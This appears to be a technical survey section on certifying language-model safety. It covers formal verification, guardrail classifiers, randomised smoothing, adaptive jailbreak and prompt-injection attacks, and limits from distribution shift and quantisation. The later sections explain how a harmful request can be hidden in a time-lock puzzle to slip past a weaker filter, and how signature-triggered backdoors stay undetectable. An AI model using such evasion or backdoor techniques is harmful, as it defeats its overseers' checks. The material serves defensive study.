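Long answers also make the lower bound on safety uninformative. If a model gives each token it chooses a probability of 0.95, a particular 32-token answer has a probability of about 0.19, and a particular 300-token answer has a probability of about $2\times10^{-7}$, far below any tolerance in the experiments. BEAVER would then confirm no answer as safe, and the lower bound on $P$ would stay at zero. The upper bound can still fall, because a single harmful beginning rules out every answer that starts with it. For long answers, it is therefore much easier to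 show with this kind of verification that a model is unsafe than that it is safe.

Thirty-two tokens are roughly 25 English words, while a chatbot's explanation often runs to several hundred tokens. BEAVER treats an answer that reaches the limit as complete, so a "safe" verdict covers only the opening. In one of the harmful answers that Nazeri and colleagues found, Llama-3.2-3B first warns that breaking into someone's Wi-Fi is illegal and unethical, and the flagged word comes only after 38 other words. A check that stopped at 32 tokens would have passed that answer.

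Short trees can still help decide which prompts to test further. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, followed at most two tokens per step for eight steps and had a language model judge the resulting fragments. Four models gave no harmful answers to 100 harmful requests when they always chose the most likely token, yet the probability of harmful fragments in the tree ranged from 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.211 for Mistral-7B. The tree's ranking of jailbreak versions of 30 of the requests agreed fairly well with their harm rates in 100 sampled answers, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73 depending on the model.

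## Proving a property for every input in a set

Formal verification aims to cover a whole set of inputs at once, including inputs that nobody has tried. For a network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$, the claim to prove is

$$f(x)\in Y\quad\text{for every }x\in X.$$

For a safety filter, $X$ might contain every way of asking for help with a nerve agent, and $Y$ every score above the blocking threshold. A single counterexample, an input in $X$ whose output is outside $Y$, refutes the claim.

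Checking text inputs one at a time is infeasible. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ prompts of 20 tokens, and checking them all at a billion per second would take $10^{91}$ seconds. Verifiers therefore treat inputs as points in space and prove the property for whole regions at once.

### Choosing a region that means something

This approach suits images because an image is a list of brightness values, and people don't notice when each value changes slightly. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe tasks in which a classifier has to keep the same label when each of an image's 3,072 values moves by up to 1/255, one step of brightness. About $10^{1465}$ digital images fall within these limits, and all of them look like the original.

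Text has no neighbourhood like this. "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a person?" differ by one word, while two versions of the same dangerous request may have no words in common. A language model converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, so a verifier can define a small ball around that vector. But Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, acknowledge that such a ball may contain few meaningful words. A correct proof over the ball can then cover almost no text beyond the original sentence.

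A competition benchmark called safeNLP builds its input sets from real text. Its designers rewrite a sentence in many ways, convert each version into 30 numbers, and draw the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier must prove that a small classifier labels every point in the box correctly. A new paraphrase can fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The proof also does not cover the much larger network that turns sentences into numbers.

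### Bounding the output of a small network

The usual technique is bound propagation, which starts from limits on the inputs and works out limits for each later quantity, layer by layer. A common building block is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$. Take two inputs between 0 and 1 and the network

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\quad y=h_1+h_2+h_3.$$

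Suppose we want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 2.5. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 1. The sum $x_1+x_2$ lies between 0 and 2, and so does $h_3$. Adding the upper limits gives $y\le4$, which is sound but too loose to prove the claim.

The bound is loose because interval arithmetic ignores the fact that $h_1$ and $h_2$ can't both be 1. The first needs $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, and the second needs $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$. The simplest example of this problem is $x-x$, which is always 0. If $x$ lies in $[0,1]$, interval arithmetic computes $[0,1]-[0,1]=[-1,1]$.

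Linear bound propagation does better by writing each limit as a formula in the inputs. Between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ never exceeds the straight line $(z+1)/2$, so

$$h_1+h_2\;\le\;\frac{x_1-x_2+1}{2}+\frac{x_2-x_1+1}{2}=1.$$

Since $x_1+x_2$ is never negative, $h_3=x_1+x_2$ exactly. The bound is now $y\le1+x_1+x_2\le3$, which is closer to 2.5 but still above it. The line is 0.5 too high at $z=0$. In a deeper network, errors like this would widen the limits in every later layer.

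### Searching case by case

Splitting the region into cases removes the remaining error. If $x_1\ge x_2$, then $h_2=0$ and $y=(x_1-x_2)+(x_1+x_2)=2x_1$. If $x_2\ge x_1$, then $y=2x_2$. Both values are at most 2, and the two cases cover every input, which proves the claim.

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. The best tools in the 2025 competition compute linear bounds and split the problem into cases only where those bounds are too loose. Even so, each ReLU whose input could have either sign may double the number of cases. An aircraft collision-avoidance network in the competition has only 300 ReLUs, but that allows up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2\times10^{90}$.

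Good bounds eliminate most of these cases in practice, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. This is because a logic puzzle made of conditions such as "A or B or not C", all of which must hold, can be encoded as a ReLU network. If 1 means true and 0 means false, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_C-x_A-x_B)$ is 1 when this condition fails and 0 when it holds. One ReLU per condition is enough to count the failures, and a few more can reject inputs other than 0 and 1. Some input then produces zero failures exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast complete verifier would also solve every such puzzle quickly. The competition uses networks built from puzzles with known answers to test whether verifiers are correct.

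### What attention adds

Language models are transformers, and their attention layers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. At each token, attention computes a score for every token available to it by multiplying one list of numbers, the query, with another, the key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each token also has a third list, its values, and the output is the weighted average of these lists.

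The product $qk$ of one query number and one key number, both between 0 and 1, has two linear upper bounds, $qk\le q$ and $qk\le k$. At $q=1$ and $k=0$, the first bound gives 1 and the second gives the true value, 0. At $q=0$ and $k=1$, they are reversed. The smaller of the two would be the best bound, but it is not linear, and the number of cases would multiply from layer to layer. Liu and colleagues instead use a mixture, $(1-\alpha)q+\alpha k$, and tune a separate $\alpha$ for each product. On six-layer classifiers, their method certified balls up to 3.6 times as large as those certified by an earlier method that always used the same bound, but it took about 85 times as long.

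The softmax is easier to bound. Suppose two tokens have values 1 and 0 and each score can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The output is highest when the first score is 1 and the second is −1, which gives $e/(e+e^{-1})\approx0.88$. With more tokens, the output is highest when the tokens with the highest values have their maximum scores and the rest have their minimum scores, so a verifier only has to sort the values and try each cut-off. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proves that no sound method can give a tighter bound from the score intervals alone.

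*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) attributes the difficulty to the product of query and key. For a single attention head, finding the worst case is NP-hard even with only two tokens, if both can vary within boxes. If the score between the tokens can change enough to alter the ratio of their weights by a factor of about three, no fast algorithm can always approximate the worst case to within 0.5% of the output's range, unless every NP problem has a fast solution. This doesn't rule out tight bounds for a particular trained model. On GPT-2 small, an early language model, Ataei's bounds were typically 4 to 20 times as tight as those from linear bound propagation.

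The most encouraging result for text concerns word substitutions. If each of 20 words can be replaced by any of 10 synonyms, there are $10^{20}$ possible sentences. Ataei finds the exact worst case for one attention head from roughly 1,900 query–key scores, because each word's contribution can be optimised separately once the query is fixed. This method doesn't extend directly to a second layer, whose inputs are mixtures of all the words and no longer vary independently.

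Verifiers that bound one operation at a time also get loose bounds for other parts of a transformer. Layer normalisation, for example, measures how spread out the 768 numbers in a GPT-2 vector are. If the vector can move by a distance $\rho$, one coordinate can move by almost $\rho$, but all 768 can't do so together. A method that bounds each coordinate separately allows them all to move that far at once, and Ataei calculates that it overestimates the quadratic part of the change by a factor of 767.

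### How large a network verifiers can handle

The table lists some recent verification tasks. The times are limits for the competition tasks and measured averages or medians for the others.

| Network | Size | Property | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 parameters | correct advice over ranges of five measurements | limit 116 s |
| Vision transformers with 2 or 3 layers | 68,000–76,000 parameters | same label when every value moves by up to 1/255 | limit 100 s |
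| Image classifiers for 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million parameters | same label after small changes | limit 100 s |
| Text classifier with 6 transformer layers | about 9 million weights in its layers | same sentiment when one word's embedding moves | 974 s |
| One attention head of GPT-2 small, 13 tokens | about 200,000 weights | limit on how far the head's output can move | 382 s |

Outside its main track, the competition also included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of that classifier's tasks change only a single pixel. α,β-CROWN won the main track, settling 2,575 tasks with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples.

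Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, has more than 800 times as many parameters as the text classifier in the table. Liu and colleagues also simplified that classifier's normalisation and let only one word vary. Methods keep improving, and Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, report tighter intervals than earlier work, especially in deeper networks. But the gap in size is too large for steady improvements of this kind to close soon.

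The properties are also much simpler than harmlessness. A sentiment classifier runs once per sentence, whereas a chatbot runs once per token, and each token it picks changes the input to the next run. A proof that no prompt in a set gets a harmful answer would have to cover every prompt and every possible answer to it.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Under the competition's stricter rules, Kaulen and colleagues count 62 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, 55 of them from one tool whose proofs are not claimed to be sound. Some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another because of rounding. In Ataei's preliminary runs, 230 of 60,154 supposed upper bounds were below a value that the network could reach, so the final method adds a correction for solver errors. A certificate should therefore name the verification software and state how it handles rounding.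 Ideally, it should also include a proof that a second program can check. The competition's organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

### Verifying the last step of a safety filter

Kezins and colleagues (May 2026) avoided the attention layers by verifying only the last step of a guardrail classifier, a model that detects harmful exchanges. They trained three such classifiers, starting from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each classifier condenses an exchange into its last hidden state $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, and then computes the score $\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$. For Llama-3.1-8B, $d$ is 4,096.

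To define a harmful region, they ran 10,000 toxic exchanges through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting points, after rotating the axes for a closer fit. If coordinate $i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the lowest score in the box is $\sigma(z_{\min})$ with

$$z_{\min}=b+\sum_{i=1}^{d}\min(w_il_i,\;w_iu_i).$$

The computation takes one pass over the coordinates, so its running time grows in proportion to $d$. It is exact because the last step is linear apart from $\sigma$, which always rises with its input. Suppose $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=0$, and the box runs from 1 to 3 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 1 in the second. Then $z_{\min}=2-1=1$ and the lowest score is 0.73, which is above the BERT classifier's threshold of 0.48. A filter with this threshold would therefore block every point in the box. If the first coordinate could fall to 0, the lowest score would be 0.27 and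 the box would contain a counterexample.

Kezins and colleagues found a counterexample for all three classifiers, both with a single box and with several smaller boxes around clusters of points. (With several boxes, one bad box is enough for this result.)

It is unclear whether these counterexamples correspond to any real text. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can turn such a point back into a prompt. They respond that some of the 10,000 exchanges already scored far below the threshold.

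| Classifier | Threshold | Lowest score among the 10,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.070 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.003 |

Some real exchanges that the dataset labels as toxic therefore get past these filters. This makes verifying the single box redundant. A box around all 10,000 points must include those the filter misses, so a counterexample was certain in advance. The result for several boxes is less predictable because the clustering can leave outliers outside every box. But the worst corner of a box combines the worst value of every coordinate, and no evidence shows that any text produces such a combination.

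A more informative test would draw the boxes only around exchanges that the filter catches. A proof would then show that the filter also catches the nearby points in each box, and a counterexample would give researchers a place to look for new failures.

The labels also matter. In one published example, the prompt is a list of sexist remarks and the response is a harmless comment about news articles. Whether the filter made a mistake depends on which of the two it should judge.

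Even a successful proof would have covered few attacks on the largest model. When Kezins and colleagues built the Llama-3.1-8B box from 9,900 harmful exchanges and tested it on 100 others, it contained only 23. An attacker who rewords a request changes its hidden state and may move it out of the box. The proof can't rule this out because it covers only the final step.

They also fitted Gaussian distributions to the harmful points and calculated how much of the fitted probability lies above the threshold, which was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT. These figures are exact for the fitted distributions but not for real prompts. On 100 held-out harmful exchanges, the BERT classifier caught 86 and the Llama classifier caught all 100, so the fitted distributions are probably a poor match for the real ones. Lowering the threshold raises BERT's figure to 100%, but the filter then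 blocks 59 of 100 harmless exchanges.

### Certificates against edited prompts

Some certificates cover a precisely defined set of edits to a prompt and work for filters of any size. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) does this with erase-and-check. Suppose an attacker takes a harmful prompt $P$ and adds up to 20 tokens of gibberish at the end to confuse the filter. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on each version made by removing the last 1 to 20 tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. One of these versions is $P$ itself, so if the filter flags $P$, the method blocks $P$ with every possible ending of up to 20 tokens.

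If a held-out test shows with 95% confidence that a filter catches at least 99% of harmful prompts from some source, this guarantee means that using the filter with erase-and-check will still catch at least 99%, with the same confidence, even if an attacker adds the worst possible ending to every prompt.

The number of filter runs depends on where the attacker can add tokens. The table shows this number for a prompt of 100 tokens, including the added tokens.

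| Edit covered | Filter runs |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens added at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens added anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 tokens scattered anywhere | 166,751 |
| Up to 20 tokens scattered anywhere | about $7\times10^{20}$ |

More runs also mean more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged each version of a harmless prompt 1% of the time, independently, 21 runs would block 19% of harmless prompts. Errors on versions of the same prompt are not independent, but the 2023 paper reports that accuracy on safe prompts falls as more tokens are erased.

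Randomised smoothing replaces the filter's verdict with a majority vote over randomly altered copies of the input. For vectors, the alteration is usually Gaussian noise with some standard deviation $s$. If a share $p$ of the noisy copies gets the verdict "harmful", with $p$ above one half, the majority verdict stays the same for every input within a distance of

$$s\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $s=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, the distance is about 1.16. This again defines the set of inputs by distance, so for embeddings it has the same weakness as the small ball. Kezins and colleagues add that the classifier needs retraining under noise.

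For text, the random alteration can hide tokens instead. Suppose each copy of a 100-token prompt keeps 10 random tokens visible, and an attacker replaces 3 of the 100. About 73% of the copies show none of the replaced tokens, so the filter's verdict on those stays the same. If it flagged 80% of the copies before the attack, it still flags at least 52%, which is a majority. The drawback is that the filter has to recognise harm from a tenth of the prompt. A developer can also only estimate the 80% by sampling, so the certificate is statistical.

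Neither guarantee covers paraphrases, because they change the harmful request itself. After rewording, $P$ is no longer among the versions that erase-and-check examines, and the 2023 paper leaves such changes to future work. In the smoothing example, if a paraphrase replaces 50 of the 100 tokens, only about 0.06% of the copies contain none of the replaced tokens, so nearly every vote could flip. These certificates are useful against attacks that add strings of gibberish, but much less useful against someone who rewords the request.

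### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

The verification methods so far don't use any knowledge of what a network's calculations are for. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests whether understanding how a network works can shorten a proof about it. The experiments used transformers with a single attention layer and no ReLU layers, trained to output the largest number in a list. The goal is to prove a lower bound on accuracy over all lists. Running the network on every list gives the exact accuracy, but even lists of four numbers from 0 to 63 require 16.8 million runs.

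A natural explanation of such a network is that it attends mainly to the largest number and copies it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how to turn an explanation into a proof. A verifier program takes the weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound on accuracy. Because the program checks the explanation against the weights, the bound is true even if the explanation is wrong, though it will be weak.

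Suppose, using invented figures, that the attention score of the largest number is at least 3 points above each of the other three. Its weight is then at least $1/(1+3e^{-3})\approx0.87$. If attending only to the largest number would put the right answer 10 points ahead, and attending only to any of the others would put it at most 20 points behind, the right answer leads by at least $0.87\times10-0.13\times20=6.1$ points. The network is therefore correct on every such list. If the scores depend only on the two numbers compared, proving this requires checking at most 4,096 pairs instead of running the network 16.8 million times.

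The shorter proof is less precise. If the largest number's score is only 1 point higher, its guaranteed weight falls to 0.48 and the guaranteed lead becomes −5.7. The list then counts as a possible failure, even if the network answers it correctly. A more detailed explanation would make it possible to prove that the network answers some of these lists correctly, but the proof would be longer. The 2024 experiments gave preliminary evidence that better understanding shortens proofs and that a tighter bound indicates a more faithful explanation.

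The method is far from applicable to a chatbot. Even in these tiny networks, the researchers could do little to shorten the part of the proof about copying. The main obstacle is what they call compounding structureless errors. Real weights contain small irregularities that no explanation accounts for, and a proof has to allow for the largest error each one could cause. These errors add up at each step until the bound is useless. The researchers suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens. That might work on larger models, but the estimates would not be sound bounds.

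## When the certified conditions no longer hold

A certificate for a deployed model holds only for certain weights, decoding settings and prompts. These conditions rarely last long in a product. Users send new kinds of prompts, attackers look for weak points, and developers retrain models, compress them and change how they sample. Developers can calculate how much some of these changes weaken the guarantee, but other changes void it entirely.

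### When the mix of prompts changes

Let attacks make up a share $q$ of the certified distribution. Write $J_A$ for the average cost on attacks and $J_0$ for the average cost on all other prompts. If the overall average is at most $b$, then

$$(1-q)\,J_0+q\,J_A\le b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad J_A\le\frac bq$$

whenever costs cannot be negative. With $b=0.4$ and $q=0.1$, the bound is 4. Costs between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1, so this rules out nothing. The model could give a maximally harmful answer to every attack and still have an overall average of only 0.1. With $b=0.01$, the average cost on attacks is at most 0.1. If costs can be negative, as in Safe RLHF, even $b/q$ fails.

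The same reasoning applies to a gradual change. If no prompt becomes more than $w$ times as common as before, the new average cost is at most $wb$. In the earlier example, poison questions grew from 1% of traffic to 20%, so $w$ is 20 and the limit rises from 0.01 to 0.20, as the average did. If people start sending prompts that never occur in the certified distribution, no finite $w$ exists, so this bound doesn't limit the average cost.

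A more general bound uses the total-variation distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. Let $P$ be the certified joint distribution of prompts and answers and $P'$ the new one. Then

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,P')=\tfrac12\sum_{x,y}\bigl|P'(x,y)-P(x,y)\bigr|,\qquad \mathbb E_{P'}[c]\le\mathbb E_P[c]+\mathrm{TV}(P,P')$$

for costs between 0 and 1. In the worst case, all the probability that moves goes from answers of cost 0 to answers of cost 1. In the example with poison questions, the distance is 0.19, so the new limit is again 0.20. This bound also allows for entirely new prompts, and for changes to the model as well as to its users.

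The distance between two prompt distributions is hard to measure from samples, because two samples of 1,000 long prompts will usually have no prompt in common, whether they come from the same distribution or completely different ones. A developer therefore has to assume a distance or run the test again on the new prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues similarly suggest that an adopter of the model can recompute their certificates on the prompts it will serve.

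### When an attacker chooses the prompts

An attacker studies the finished defence, tries prompts and improves those that come closest to working. Even an unskilled attacker whose prompts each have a 1% chance of working has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries.

Pandit and colleagues object to Lagrangian training because they consider guarantees for each instance essential against jailbreaks. The objection applies equally to CS-RLHF, since their own theorem bounds only an average.

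Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each. They used gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, automated search and a contest with more than 500 human participants. Some of the defences guard against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or message make a model act against its user's interests. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

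| Type of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions | Added text tells the model what to do or refuse | 95% or more |
| Training on known attacks | The model learns to resist collected examples | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | A separate classifier blocks suspicious text | 71% for one filter, over 90% for three |
| Hidden checks | The system runs a secret test that hostile text should disturb | 95% for one, every case for the other |

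The tests differed, so the rates can be compared within a single defence but not between rows. Against one model trained to ignore injected instructions, a fixed set of attacks succeeded in 2% of cases and adaptive search succeeded in 96%. A confidence interval around the 2% would have been correct for the fixed set, and more samples from that set would only have narrowed it.

Keeping a check hidden helped a little in one case. Attacks generated by a search got past the check 76% of the time when the search had no information about the defence, and 95% of the time when it had full information. A certificate should therefore assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.

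These attackers had plenty of computing power and, when attacking filters, saw the filter's confidence scores, which may be unusual advantages. Hiding the scores and limiting the number of attempts would make attacks harder, but nobody has proved by how much. But the human participants succeeded in every scenario, even with limited information and feedback.

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes an earlier attack that broke one published defence every time. That attack differed from the one in the defence's original evaluation by just three modifications. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that current training may provide only bounded robustness against strong attackers.

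A developer can still certify resistance to a particular attack. The developer fixes the attack software and its budget, runs it on randomly chosen harmful goals and counts the successes. If the attack fails on all 299 goals in a sample, we can be 95% confident that it succeeds on at most 1% of goals from the same source. This result doesn't cover a better attack. On some of the scenarios Nasr and colleagues tested, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time.

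A proof over a set of inputs covers every input in the set, including the one an attacker would choose. Randomised smoothing and erase-and-check have this advantage too, within the edits they allow. An attacker therefore has to use an input outside the set, which is often easy with text.

### When the weights change

Customers often fine-tune a model on their own data after its safety training. *RAS* (2026), a paper on measuring refusals, cites a 2024 study whose title includes the claim that fine-tuning "compromises safety, even when users do not intend to". Safety tests should therefore cover models fine-tuned on harmless data as well as malicious data. *Q-resafe* (2025) offers a template, though for compressed models. It uses harmful instructions with harmful answers, ten handwritten examples that encourage obedience without toxic content, and ordinary data meant to make the model more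 useful.

Compression is an even more common change. Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, typically 4 instead of 16, so that it fits on a laptop or phone. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six models in up to nine formats. In ten of the 45 compressed versions, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points, although measured answer quality stayed about the same or improved. In the worst case, a 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-1B, refusals fell by 68 points while the main quality score rose by 8, so a developer who checked only quality would have approved it. Language models did all the judging, but all ten results held when a second judge was used.

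Quantisation doesn't always make a model less safe. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small models with their 4-bit versions. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts before quantisation and 34.8% afterwards. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at spotting harm. Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant change on the jailbreak prompts. But when Kaya forced it to begin with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the share of harmful continuations rose from 18.0% before quantisation to 24.2% afterwards.

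Kaya then tested whether any error of the same size would have had this effect. Shuffled or random errors as large as the real rounding error shifted behaviour in both directions, and the average shift was close to zero. Scaling the real error up or down changed behaviour almost in proportion. The pattern of rounding therefore matters, and the result can't be predicted from the number of bits alone. The popular 4-bit format Q4_K_M shifted neither Llama nor Qwen. Kadadekar also found only small changes in refusals with that format, though one of the six models failed the study's wider safety checks.

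The two studies' results differ for other formats. Kadadekar found that quantising Llama-3.2-3B with a method called AWQ lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests by 23 points, while Kaya's AWQ version of the same model showed no comparable shift on jailbreaks. The studies used different prompts, judges and conversion software. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports that 4-bit quantisation increased deception and the share of unsafe requests fulfilled, even though the model still followed clear instructions well. Because the results vary this much, a developer has to test the exact file that users will run.

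A calculation could replace retesting only if the KL divergence between the old and new models' complete answers were small. The total-variation distance is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, so an average divergence of 0.02 would add at most 0.1 to the certified cost. However, the divergence accumulates with every token. For the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B, Kaya measured a loss of 0.038 in log-likelihood per token on the original model's own answers. If we treat this as the divergence per token, a 128-token answer has a divergence of 4.9 and the bound is 1.56, which is useless because total-variation distance never exceeds 1.

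After any change in weights, the developer must repeat the held-out test, remeasure the cost model's error and recompute the bounds on individual prompts. Even very mild compression requires new bounds. Kaya's 8-bit versions had nearly the same average rates of harm as the originals, but the verdict changed on between 3% and 10% of prompts with a forced opening. A proof about a separate filter remains valid if the filter doesn't change.

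Each compressed version also counts as another test, so the Bonferroni correction applies. To certify that five versions each have a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence overall, each must pass about 4,600 prompts without a failure.

### When the decoding or the conversation changes

Changing the temperature can greatly change the probability of harm. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results. If a model at temperature 1 begins with a refusal 99.9% of the time and a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, the harmful opening has a probability of 3.1% at temperature 2 and about 0.005% at temperature 0.7. Lowering the temperature can also make harm more likely. If the harmful opening has a probability of 60% at temperature 1, greedy decoding (temperature 0) chooses it every time.

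Kaya notes that earlier studies found that safety verdicts changed with the temperature and even with the random seed. Changing the decoding settings therefore requires a new held-out test and new bounds for each prompt, even if the weights stay the same.

Some interfaces let the user write the start of the model's answer, and the model then generates the rest conditional on that opening. If the certified probability of harm is at most $h$ and the opening has probability $m$, the probability of harm after that opening is at most $h/m$, for the same reason that attacks are bounded by $b/q$. With $h=0.01$ and $m=0.001$, the bound is 10, which again rules out nothing because it exceeds 1. On Kaya's harmful requests, the original Qwen2.5-3B almost never complied when it chose its own opening, but it complied 18.0% of the time after eight forced tokens.

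In a conversation, the prompt includes everything said so far, so a certificate for single messages doesn't cover the second turn. Even if each turn independently had only a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, a 50-turn conversation would have a 39% chance of containing at least one. The developer can certify conversations by treating each one as a single sample and recording its worst answer. These must be new conversations with the model being tested, because what users write depends on the replies they get.

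### Behaviour that training makes rare but does not remove

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain conditions a suitable prompt can bring out bad behaviour however rare it is. They write the model as a mixture,

$$\mathbb P=\alpha\,\mathbb P_-+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb P_+,$$

where $\mathbb P_-$ behaves badly, $\mathbb P_+$ behaves well and $\alpha$ is the small initial weight of the bad part. The prompt consists of sentences that $\mathbb P_-$ would be likely to write. Each one is evidence that the text comes from $\mathbb P_-$, so the model's continuation becomes more like it.

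If each sentence raises the log odds of $\mathbb P_-$ by at least $\beta$ on average, the theorem guarantees that some prompt of

$$\frac1\beta\left(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\epsilon+\log4\right)$$

sentences brings the model's average behaviour to within $\epsilon$ of the bad part's level. Take $\alpha=e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion, and $\beta=5$. Each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148, so four sentences make the two parts equally likely and a fifth makes the bad one 148 times as likely. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula also gives about five sentences. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds fewer than two.

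These numbers are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues consider possible for Llama models. In an experiment with Llama 2 13B chat, a few sentences changed the model's behaviour, and a protective system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. The experiment used separately fine-tuned models to stand in for the bad part, and it tested personality and political traits, not dangerous assistance.

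The theory also covers two common defences. Choosing the best of $n$ answers adds only $(\log n)/\beta$ sentences to the required prompt, even with a perfect judge. In a conversation, the model's refusals are evidence for $\mathbb P_+$, so the user has to write more in total than with a single prompt.

The paper's abstract claims that prompts can raise the probability of any behaviour that has a nonzero probability. The theorem also requires the bad part of the model to keep behaving badly after every prompt, and its sentences to remain distinguishable from the rest of the model's however long the text gets. If a model ignores its context and writes a harmful sentence 1% of the time, no prompt can raise that rate. The assumptions are more plausible for real language models, which depend heavily on context, but nobody has shown that a particular chatbot satisfies them.

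If the theorem's assumptions hold, no certificate based on making harm rare can cover prompts of unlimited length. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length may help in theory. A limit alone doesn't certify safety, because the theorem shows that a long enough prompt can elicit harmful output but doesn't rule out that a shorter one could too.

The result is also compatible with systems that *cannot* produce harmful text. For example, a product could sort customer messages into 12 departments and allow the model to output only a department's name. No prompt could then make it explain how to build a weapon. The task has to be narrow, because even a one-word answer can be dangerous, such as "yes" to someone who asks whether it is safe to mix bleach and ammonia. If the output controls a tool, the developer also has to check what the tool does.

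### Filters that are weaker than the model

Many products put a small, fast filter in front of a large model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to show that for some models every such filter fails.

Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that anyone can read after a long computation but not sooner. A standard version requires squaring a number $t$ times and keeping only the remainder after division by $n$, where $n$ is the product of two primes. If the starting number is 2, $n=77$ and $t=10$, the result is 16. Whoever made the puzzle knows that $77=7\times11$ and can just compute $2^4=16$. With huge primes and a large $t$, everyone else has to do all the squarings in order.

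The attacker locks a harmful request in such a puzzle. An innocent prompt can be worded in many ways, and the attacker uses the locked message to choose the wording, so the result looks like any other prompt. The model has time to recover the puzzle, solve it and follow the request, but a much faster filter can't detect the request.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide a message, and that the filter has much less computing time than the model. It also requires a model built to look for such puzzles, which Ball and colleagues admit is contrived. They reply that vulnerabilities in cryptography have often looked contrived until someone exploited them. Two further theorems cover filters with more computing time, provided the model has a secret key that lets it read hidden requests.

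This rules out a general proof that a fast prompt filter will protect *any* model. It doesn't show that filters fail on an ordinary model, so the theorems don't support the conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. A developer can still prove properties of a particular filter on a particular set of prompts, or use a filter with as much computing power as the model, although that filter needs its own safety case.

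Filters that read the answer are in a better position. Ball and colleagues point out that such filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. In their impossibility result for answer filters, they define harm through a puzzle no efficient filter can solve. A certificate with a computable oracle avoids this problem because the filter can run the oracle.

### Backdoors that no test can find

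A backdoor is a hidden trigger that whoever trained the model can use to change its behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how to add one to any model using digital signatures, which are easy to check but practically impossible to forge. The model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody who can only send inputs and read outputs will find the trigger in a reasonable time.

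A held-out test of such a model can correctly find a low average cost, because random prompts almost never contain a valid signature. The owner of the key can still cause harm at will. Because the backdoor is undetectable, no quick test with this kind of access can prove that a clean model has no bad inputs. Such a test would have to fail on the backdoored copy, and that difference would reveal the backdoor.

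Access to the weights can help detect backdoors, but the 2022 paper also describes some that stay hidden from someone who sees all the weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that these apply only to networks with a single layer of random weights from a known distribution. A later extension to language models depends on a form of program obfuscation that is still impractical.

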